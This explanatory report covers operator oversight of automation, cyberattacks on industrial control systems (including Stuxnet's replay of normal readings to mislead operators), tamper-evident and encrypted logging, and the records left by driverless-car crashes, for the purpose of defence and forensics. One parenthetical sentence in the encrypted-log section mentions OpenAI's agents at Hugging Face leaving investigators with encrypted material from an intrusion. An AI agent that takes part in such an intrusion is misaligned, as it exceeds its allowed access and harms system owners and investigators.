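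Situation awareness is harder to judge because researchers measure it in different ways. One method is to pause the simulation and ask operators factual questions. Another is to ask them afterwards to rate their own awareness, which may measure confidence more than knowledge. One reviewed study used both methods and found an improvement on the factual questions but not in the ratings. Only nine of the 17 studies measured awareness, and their results were split between improvement and no effect. The ship navigators' awareness improved without extra workload.

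The review found that transparency helped less when people only monitored the automation than when they also had to respond to it or take over. Most of the monitoring studies did not measure performance, since participants had no task except watching. There is therefore little evidence about the common situation in which a supervisor watches for hours and then has to intervene.

### Few experiments with time pressure or failing automation

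A wrong recommendation is easier for an operator to handle than a controller that is already doing the wrong thing, because the operator can reject the recommendation. Most of the experiments above tested wrong recommendations. Of the experiments described here, only the Halden studies combined licensed crews, a realistic plant, and faults that crews had to handle while the plant kept running.

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms through three equipment failures, though most of them were engineering students. In the hardest failure, an automatic temperature controller stopped working, and so did the manual control for the cooling water. One group had an AI system that suggested what to do, in addition to the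 written procedures on a screen.

Many in that group preferred the procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realized they didn't have time to follow the procedures properly. Others tried to use both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none managed to. These are the researchers' observations, not a measured comparison, but they suggest that people are most likely to rely on an AI's advice when they have the least time to check it.

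In much faster events, operators have little time to take in the automation's reasons. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff monitored a self-driving car or drone as other vehicles closed in from about 50 metres at 15 metres per second, which takes just over three seconds. Participants rated their situation awareness higher when they also wore a vest that vibrated on the side the danger was coming from than when they had screens alone, and their workload did not rise. The vest indicated only where the danger was. Participants did not have to take control, so the experiment did not test whether they would have reacted in time.

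Halden has begun to study failing automation directly. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) distinguishes simple failures, such as a loss of power to the automation, from "systemic" ones, in which each part may work as designed but the whole still goes wrong. Examples of systemic failures include MCAS acting on a false sensor reading, automatic systems working against each other, and automation hiding a fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. In the new experiments, researchers use a simulated small reactor with one operator at a time to look for ways to help operators with such failures. A conference programme from IFE (2024) lists a talk on the second experiment.

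Richard and colleagues point out that operators can learn when to rely on a system only if its performance is reasonably stable. An AI agent that accumulates memories may behave differently from one week to the next, so a display that helps operators in a test may help less once the agent has changed.

### What students can show about trained crews

Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used non-experts, typically university students. Critics can reasonably question how much a student with an hour of training on a simplified task can reveal about a reactor crew. Experts know what normal readings look like, work in teams and have practised procedures, so they may need explanations less or be better at spotting bad ones.

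Jamieson and Skraaning have some evidence for this objection. Laboratory studies had suggested that more automation improves people's performance in routine work but worsens it when the automation fails, much as Bainbridge argued. Researchers call this the lumberjack model, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They had described the results in a 2018 presentation as inconsistent with it. If this laboratory finding does not carry over to trained crews, laboratory findings about transparency may not either.

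On the other hand, studies of experts are small. NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* records that one licensed crew took part in the laboratory's studies in 2022 and seven in 2023. Suppose seven crews each try two displays, and six do better with the same one. If the displays were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. Researchers would not normally count that as a reliable difference, so a study of this size can easily miss a real benefit. Experiments with students can recruit more people and control conditions more tightly. The NRC has tried to combine the advantages of both by running three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator.

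The objection matters most for agents that act on their own. Much of the favourable evidence on these agents comes from students and other non-experts in simplified military tasks, while the licensed crews who supervised such an agent at Halden noticed less when they had more to look at. The objection matters less for the other findings because they come from professionals. Licensed nuclear operators benefited from seeing what small automatic devices were doing, and the ship navigators whose awareness improved were also professionals.

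## Attacks on industrial control systems: false, erased and encrypted records

More information helps operators only if it is true and keeps arriving. An industrial control system is the network of computers that runs equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. An intruder in this network can falsify the readings, destroy the devices that send them, or encrypt the computers that store them. The accidents described so far damaged records by chance, but an intruder can choose the records that operators depend on most.

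### Stuxnet: normal readings from a plant under attack

Stuxnet was malware, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that often broke even without sabotage. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analyzed the code and found two separate attacks that would have misled operators in different ways.

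The earlier attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control room's screens looked normal and nothing triggered the software alarms. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates this version to late 2007. The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. Langner found that it only stopped the controller from updating the speeds in its memory, although many accounts say that it also replayed old readings. Any screen that took its figures from that memory would have shown the last speed before the attack. Rotors normally run at a constant speed, so a frozen number looked right, much as the stuck chart pens did in Ohio in 2003.

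The operators could still see that centrifuges were failing. One screen showed a green dot for each centrifuge that was running and a grey dot for each one that the plant's protection system had isolated. But grey dots were common at Natanz, and the screen did not show what had caused the failures.

Better evidence was available outside the control system. Langner notes that staff near the machines might have heard the later attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because it slowed at least 164 centrifuges almost to a stop and then sped them up again. At the normal 63,000 revolutions a minute, a rotor turns 1,050 times a second. If the hum follows the rotation, its pitch would have started about two octaves above middle C and fallen until nobody could hear it.

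International inspectors also had their own count of the centrifuges. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the plant had 8,692 installed in November 2009, and that Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of use by the following February. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged this to be more breakage than expected, even for such an unreliable design. They treated Stuxnet as a possible cause, not a proven one. A count of broken machines could not show that the readings were false. The false readings came to light only after a Belarusian anti-virus company found the later version of Stuxnet in 2010 and outside researchers analysed it. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own that year.

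Iran kept the plant running by replacing centrifuges, of which it had about 5,000 in reserve in mid-2010. Warrick reported in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that inspectors watched on surveillance cameras as Iran removed more than a tenth of the centrifuges within six months and brought in hundreds of new ones. Langner nevertheless estimated that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back by two years.

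A computer could have detected the replay, because real sensor readings fluctuate slightly and the same 21 seconds would have repeated about 171 times in an hour. A more careful forgery would pass that test, so a safer check is a gauge that does not send its reading through the suspect controller, such as a dial on the pipe itself. Another is to measure a second quantity that has to change along with the first, as water flow does with pressure in the furnace example.

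### Ukraine, 2015: operators locked out of their own screens

On December 23, 2015, operators at Ukrainian power companies saw their cursors move by themselves as intruders opened circuit breakers. The attack hit more than 50 substations belonging to three companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

The operators knew almost at once that someone else had control, but they could do nothing from their desks. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the intruders changed the passwords so that staff could not log back in. About two and a half hours later, one control centre lost its backup power and could not restart its system, which left its operators with no view of the network.

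Thousands of bogus calls also jammed at least one company's call centre, so customers could not report where the power was off. The company thus lost a source of information that did not depend on its computers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concluded that the aim of the calls was more likely to frustrate customers than to hide the extent of the blackout.

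The companies sent engineers to the substations to operate the equipment by hand and restored power within about six hours. The intruders had ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff were still operating the breakers on site more than two months later. The intruders also wiped some computers completely and deleted only the logs on others. SANS and E-ISAC found that losing view of the system delayed the repair but did not cause the blackout.

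The American government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, relies on interviews with staff at six organisations because the visiting team could not independently review the technical evidence. It advises companies to have a plan for running or shutting down safely that assumes the control system is actively interfering with safe operation, whereas most emergency plans assume only that it has stopped. SANS and E-ISAC also advise companies to lock away a known good copy of their control programs and settings.

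### Poland, 2025: a repair that deleted the evidence

Ten years later, on December 29, 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants in Poland during snowstorms and freezing weather. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* says officials formally attributed the wider campaign to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, did not say who attacked the smaller of the two plants.

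The intruders disabled the devices that connect each farm to its local grid operator. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. Even if all 30 had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable. The loss of contact therefore did little harm that day, though it could have mattered if the grid operators had needed to change the farms' output.

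The larger heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, had security software that watched decoy files nobody had any reason to edit. When malware began overwriting them, the software blocked it, including on more than 100 machines where the malware was already running. Like the dial on the pipe, the decoys were useful because they did not depend on the system under attack to report its own condition.

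The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. Staff saw the shutdown and found that the controllers had stopped and could not be changed without a password. Contractors were doing maintenance, so staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. At about 7:30 they began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat.

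The staff's repair worked even though their explanation was wrong, much as the Lion Air crew stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed. But the mistake left them exposed, because the intruder remained in the plant's network until about 10:10. For more than two and a half hours, the staff were restoring equipment that the intruder could have attacked again. The reset also deleted the controllers' logs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that nobody could recover them.

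The plant reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other incidents that day, and then spent more than three months working backwards from the damage.

| Record | What happened to it | What investigators learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs on the plant's Siemens controllers | The staff's reset deleted them | Nothing |
| Data on the controller the intruder used to get into the plant | The intruder damaged the storage | Nothing |
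| Firewall log at a wind farm | The intruder's reset deleted it | Nothing |
| Event log on a wind farm's mobile router | It survived the intruder's reset | When the intruder logged in |
| The mobile phone company's logs | The intruder did not delete them | Which devices had communicated |
| Network logs at the plant | They survived | The approximate order of the attack |

The Record attributes the whole reconstruction to the router, whose older software happened to keep its event log through a reset. CERT Polska gives more weight to combining logs from different sources. Investigators could connect events at two unrelated sites by matching times in the mobile company's logs with times in the plant's. The mobile company's logs were also the only ones in the table that neither the plant nor the wind farm stored.

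The staff had good reason to put heating ahead of evidence on a freezing morning, just as the Three Mile Island crew had good reason to erase the queue of alarms. A plant can avoid this choice by sending each log entry to another computer as soon as the controller writes it, so that a reset deletes only the controller's copy. CERT Polska recommends this kind of central logging for the devices that link a plant to the mobile network. It also wants companies to report unexplained failures, not only confirmed attacks. The Record notes that the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity law has narrower reporting requirements.

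### Norsk Hydro, 2019: running factories from paper

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Early on March 19, 2019, it spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, describes a 4 a.m. call between two of the company's IT staff. By then, production lines had stopped at some of its 170 plants, and others were switching to manual operation.

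Staff at Hydro could not open the company's records, so they did not have to judge whether the records were reliable. One of the company's first steps was to post a notice at its main entrance telling employees not to turn on their computers. Havtil, the Norwegian safety regulator, reports that someone had to write the notice by hand because nobody could use a printer.

The ransomware did not directly attack the machinery's controllers, so workers could still watch the metal and the machines, but they lost much of the information around the process. BTW Media, summarizing the company's notices, says that two business areas had stoppages because they could not connect to their production systems. The plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium was largely unaffected. Its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed out all the orders every Monday for a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday,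 when the binder was a day old; by Sunday it would have been almost a week out of date and probably less useful.

Hydro's power stations also escaped, because Norwegian emergency rules require their systems to be separate from the rest of the company's network. The smelters kept up normal production with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for customers such as builders and car makers, did much worse, and Hydro expected it to reach only 60% of normal output by the following Monday. It may have done worse because an extrusion plant needs the details of each customer's order, while a smelter makes much the same product every day. Hydro reported no safety incidents from the attack in those first days.

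Manual operation kept the factories going, but Hydro's finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, told Computer Weekly that normal or near-normal production took a lot of extra effort and that restoring several thousand servers would be slow. Hydro did not pay the ransom. It checked and cleaned every computer in the company and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. Hydro estimated that the attack cost about 800 million Norwegian kroner.

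### How a tamper-evident log works

Hydro's staff at least knew which files they had lost. If an intruder secretly edits a log instead, the file still opens normally but misleads investigators. A tamper-evident log lets readers detect such edits.

It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a tamper-evident log, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

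**h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))**

Here m(i) is the text of entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The first entry has nothing before it, so the log uses an agreed starting value, h(0).

Suppose the furnace's log holds three pressure readings: 52, 17 and 50. A toy hash function, simple enough to do by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new reading and keeps the last two digits. With a starting value of 10, the log calculates:

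1. 7 × 10 + 52 = 122, so the first fingerprint is 22.
2. 7 × 22 + 17 = 171, so the second is 71.
3. 7 × 71 + 50 = 547, so the third is 47.

An intruder who wants to hide the drop in pressure changes the second reading from 17 to 51. Anyone who checks the log by repeating the calculation now gets 7 × 22 + 51 = 205, and the last two digits are 05. The log has 71, so the second entry no longer matches.

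The intruder can replace the 71 with 05, but then the third entry no longer matches, because 7 × 5 + 50 = 85 and the log has 47. If the intruder also replaces the 47 with 85, every entry matches. Operators can then detect the forgery only if they have a copy of the original final fingerprint, 47, somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

This toy function would be easy to cheat. Changing the third reading to 12 would bring the final fingerprint back to 47, since 7 × 5 + 12 = 47. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible fingerprints and was designed to make it infeasible to find a second text with the same fingerprint. Its fingerprint is only 32 bytes, however long the log is, so sending a copy elsewhere every minute uses very little bandwidth. The interval matters because an intruder can still rewrite any entries made since the last copy was sent. Each copy should also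 include the number of entries, so that a log with its end cut off is obviously too short.

Even a perfect chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. A tamper-evident log at Natanz would have preserved the replayed readings, and every fingerprint would have matched. A chain also does not cover events that nobody logged. At the larger Polish heat plant, the intruder added a firewall rule and switched off logging for the traffic that the rule allowed. The firewall did record the new rule, so an alarm for any change to the logging settings could have drawn attention to it.

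The chain cannot restore lost data either. At the smaller Polish plant, a stored fingerprint would have proved only that the controllers' logs were missing, which staff could already see. Investigators needed a full copy of the entries on another machine.

### Who holds the key to an encrypted log

Logs are worth encrypting because they can contain user names, network addresses and the settings of every device in a plant. CERT Polska found that the intruders in Poland were especially interested in documents about industrial control systems, and such intruders would learn a great deal from a detailed log.

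Encryption can also shut out the people trying to help. If the key is on a server that the intruder has wiped, or if its holder can reach it only through a network that is down, the company has done to its own log what ransomware did to Hydro's files. (OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face left investigators with a related problem in 2026, encrypted material for which the intruder had chosen the key.)

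One remedy is public-key encryption, which uses one key to encrypt log entries and another to decrypt them. The plant's computers have only the encryption key, and the decryption key is kept separately, for example on a device in a safe. An intruder who takes over a plant computer then cannot decrypt the old entries, and if the computer is destroyed, the decryption key can still be used to read copies stored elsewhere.

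Somebody must still be able to get the decryption key at four in the morning. Suppose each possible keyholder is unreachable one night in ten (an invented figure).

| Arrangement | Nights when nobody can read the log | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| One person has the key | 10% | One key |
| Three people each have a full copy | 0.1% | Any one of three keys |
| Three people each have a part, and any two parts make the key | 2.8% | Two of the three parts |

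The last arrangement fails when two or all three people are unreachable, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. This arrangement is a reasonable compromise for most plants, but the figures hold only if the holders are unreachable independently of one another. An attack that disables the telephones, as in Ukraine, could cut off all three at once. At least two parts should therefore be within driving distance, with the holders' addresses on paper.

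Fetching a decryption key also takes time. The furnace operator had two minutes to spare, so live readings and recent alarms should be readable in the control room without a key, and the locks on the door can protect them. Strong encryption is better suited to the stored archive, since the people who need those records usually have hours or weeks.

Ransomware can encrypt a log that is already encrypted, so a company needs a copy that is disconnected from the network. If staff make the copy every night, it can be up to 24 hours old and may be missing the hours of the attack, which investigators want most. A one-way link can fill the gap by sending each new entry to a separate machine through hardware that cannot carry anything back. CISA recommends such links, called data diodes, wherever one-way communication is enough. An intruder could still send false entries through the link, but could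 not use it to delete earlier ones.

Companies often encrypt their backups, and a backup is useless if its only key was on a server the company has lost. A company can test all of this fairly cheaply by unplugging the network one night and timing how long the shift takes to open last week's log.

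## Driverless-car crashes: what remote staff saw and what the car recorded

When a driverless car crashes, there is no driver to explain what it did. Its operators are remote staff who see the street through the car's sensors. The detailed record of the crash goes to the company that runs or built the car, so police, regulators and injured people have to ask that company for it. After a 2023 crash in San Francisco, a company had a clear video within hours but did not point out the worst part to regulators. In a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, a carmaker said for more than a year that it could not find the key record, which was on its own servers.

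### Cruise, October 2023: nine seconds in San Francisco

Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

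Much of the public evidence comes from a filing Cruise (2024) made to a Californian regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what staff knew and told officials, and an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent, with many passages blacked out. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also pointed out that the firm's clients included both GM and Cruise, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

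Exponent timed the events from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | On the street | In the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph | It has tracked both correctly, but its planning does not allow for a collision between them |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | This is the last moment when braking could avoid her |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right | It has detected something in the way but is losing track of what |
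| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | It registers a collision on the car's side |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph | It is trying to pull over |
| 5.8 | | One rear wheel has turned differently from the others, so it treats the car as faulty and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

The software misidentified which side of the car hit the woman because it calculated the point of impact from the last positions it had tracked. She was lying face down, and the laser sensors it relied on detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

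Misclassifying the collision as a side impact mattered because the car responded differently to frontal and side collisions. After a frontal collision with a person, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side collision, it was supposed to get out of traffic by pulling over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software kept searching for somewhere to stop. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

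Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, but an alert driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified them as part of a person or tracked them.

Cruise's remote assistance staff, who help driverless cars over a data connection, were in Arizona. According to notes from a later internal review, one of them saw the woman flung onto the car's hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to confirm these accounts. Even someone who understood immediately would have had only seven seconds to stop the car after it moved off. Cruise told officials that remote staff gave their first input after the car had stopped. Cruise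 did not ask them until October 10 what they had seen.

### What staff knew, hour by hour

| Time | Inside Cruise | What outsiders heard or saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 9:45 p.m. | Contractors are at the scene. One notices blood two to three car lengths from where the car stopped | |
| 12:53 a.m. | Leaders have a 14-second video that ends before the dragging | A press statement describes only the collision |
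| 2:14 a.m. | The car's full 45-second video is ready, but nobody gets an alert | |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells a chat channel of 77 staff that the car seems to have moved with the woman underneath | |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff get the alert about the full video | |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to change the public statement | Journalists continue to hear that the car stopped at once |
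| 10:30 a.m. | | Federal regulators see a video that keeps cutting out |
| 11:30 a.m. | | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sees a video, and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | | Federal regulators receive the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | | Cruise's written report to them leaves out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | | City officials see the full video clearly and ask about the second movement |

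Staff did not see the full video for more than four hours because the system notified them only after all of the car's other data had also uploaded. The contractor who saw the blood took photographs but was told to bring the phone in instead of posting them to the usual channel, so the pictures did not reach the company's database until 2:23 a.m. The database logged who opened it but not which pictures they viewed, so investigators could not establish who had seen the evidence.

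The engineer worked out from the remote assistance centre's computerized recording of the car's path alone that the car had moved one or two car lengths after the impact. By about 6 a.m., more than 100 people were discussing this movement in a meeting. After that, understanding what the controller had done was no longer Cruise's problem.

Cruise staff planned to play the full video to each regulator and answer questions, expecting that the video would need no explanation. Before the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue". But nobody from Cruise raised it at the meeting, where the presenter showed the video from a home computer with a poor connection. Some of those present also remembered the presenter pausing the video after the impact to take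 questions and never restarting it.

Cruise and the DMV still disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed at the next meeting. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present said they had played all 45 seconds, but one agreed with the DMV. A check of the presenter's computer did not resolve the dispute. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video but that connection problems might well have hidden the end.

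The afternoon meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials is useful evidence here. The video worked, and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two Cruise employees who had never seen the full video also noticed the movement immediately, and one compared the experience to a "jolt of lightning". If the DMV's eight or so officials had seen the same pictures clearly, at least one of them would probably have asked about it. (Some Cruise staff recalled that officials had looked away in shock.)

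The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, from September 2024, imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports omitted that the car had dragged the woman. A paralegal prepared both reports and, before filing the second, asked colleagues for any news about the incident and the woman's condition. One colleague, referring to her condition, replied that there was none, and Cruise reported to NHTSA that nothing had changed.

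Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and misjudgment. That conclusion now looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said an update would have kept the car still on October 2. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the same filing, reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA later closed its investigation because Cruise had recalled the software and no longer had driverless cars on public roads.

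### Benavides v. Tesla: a record nobody could find

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to stay in charge, so the operator in this case was in the car. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

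After a crash, a Tesla sends the company data that include whether Autopilot was on, according to the engineer Philip Koopman in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The car's computer packs detailed camera and sensor data into one compressed file, called a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's system then unpacks the file, spreads its contents across several servers, and indexes them under one number for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip. Staff can search for either number.

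The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do once the company confirms that it has received the file. On most computers, deleting a file removes it from the directory but leaves the data on the chip until something overwrites it, so an expert may be able to recover the file. But switching the computer back on could destroy the data, because the computer may update its software and write over the same space. At the smaller Polish heat plant, a well-meant reset destroyed the controllers' logs.

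About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician there copied some data onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the technician later testified to never having switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had been sending data during the visit.

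The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla handed over video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had searched for both index numbers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car never sent one. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Highway Patrol. They refused Tesla's proposal to switch on the Autopilot computer and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had years of practice with damaged Teslas. Working from a copy of the chip's contents, greentheonly found the snapshot data within minutes. The chip also held Tesla's confirmation that it had received the file.

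Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said it had no reason to hide data that helped its case. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled the police and that someone at the company had later tried to delete the file. A Tesla software manager testified that somebody had probably deliberately deleted the copy in the central database. The index entry may have been gone while the files remained, which would fit both accounts because a search of the index would have found nothing. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

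Both sides thought the recovered data supported their case. The data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the crash. The plaintiffs also said that separate log data showed the radar picking up the parked SUV when it was more than 350 feet, or 3.8 seconds, away.

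At 62 mph, a car braking hard at an assumed 0.7 g needs about 183 feet to stop. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 136 feet, for a total of about 320 feet. A warning at 170 feet would have been too late to prevent the crash by braking, though it could have made the crash less severe. A warning at 350 feet might just have been enough for a quick driver. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The detection distances don't show whether that is true, because a person may see the end of a road long before the car's software does.

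In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation at about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In its request to set the verdict aside, Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the jury a good deal.

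Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn it or reduce the punitive damages. The plaintiffs answered the appeal in September, arguing that the jury had enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The case was still open in November, when Curley reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

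### Waymo, December 2025: too many questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a power outage knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Each request was a sensible precaution, and Waymo had introduced the checks when its fleet was much smaller.

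The arithmetic differs from that of the alarm printer at Three Mile Island, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not ask anything else. The queue therefore stops growing once enough cars are stuck. Suppose a fleet has *N* cars and *c* remote staff, each answer takes *s* minutes, and a car drives for *t* minutes on average between one answer and its next question. When the staff are overloaded, they give *c*/*s* answers a minute, and:

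**average wait, including the answer = *Ns*/*c* − *t***

If the result is zero or less, the staff can keep up on average. This example uses invented figures of 1,000 cars, 10 staff and half a minute per answer.

| Situation | Driving time between questions | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 120 minutes | Almost none | About 4 |
| Power cut | 20 minutes | 50 − 20 = 30 minutes | 600 |
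| Power cut, with cars that ask less often | 60 minutes | Little, apart from chance bunching | About 8 |

The team of ten is too small for the power cut, though a manager might reasonably think it too large on the ordinary day, when only about four staff are busy at any moment. With ten staff, the power cut leaves 600 cars in the road. Keeping up would take at least 25 staff, and more in practice because questions arrive in bunches. The company would have to find the extra staff within minutes of the power failing.

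Waymo chose the cheaper approach of having its cars request help less often. It said it would update the software so that cars receive information about power cuts and can cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights are out. As a result, people check fewer of the cars' decisions on a day when the streets are unusually confusing. A company could limit that risk by having staff answer the hardest requests first.

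Stopping is usually a safe response when a single driverless car can't handle a situation. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive, and for one taxi it often is. Shutdown no longer meets both conditions when hundreds of cars stop at once and block buses and fire engines.

### What recorders and crash reports must contain

Most new American cars have an event data recorder, which is similar to an airliner's flight recorder but much simpler. Carmakers can choose whether to install one, but federal rules specify what it must store, including speed, accelerator and brake use, seat belts, airbags and the sudden change in speed during the crash. Recorders have long had to store readings from the five seconds before a crash, taken twice a second. A rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, and gives carmakers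 time to adapt. At 62 mph, a car travels about 455 feet in five seconds and about a third of a mile in 20 seconds.

The data the recorder must save do not include camera images, what the car's software detected, or whether automation was driving. A crash with a pedestrian may not trigger the recorder. The rules require it to save data when the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag goes off. Assuming a 1,700-kilogram car hits a 70-kilogram person at 18.6 mph, the impact itself slows the car by about 0.7 mph.

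California also requires driverless cars to store their sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This would have covered the Nissan hitting the woman in San Francisco, but not the dragging, which came after the collision. The DMV asked Cruise for video from 60 seconds before the impact until police had the car disabled, which is more than the legal minimum.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. It requires a separate record of who was driving. The car must log, to within a second, when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The record must have room for at least 2,500 entries, which are enough to settle whether the person or the automation was in control but do not show what the sensors detected. The United States does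 not apply the regulation.

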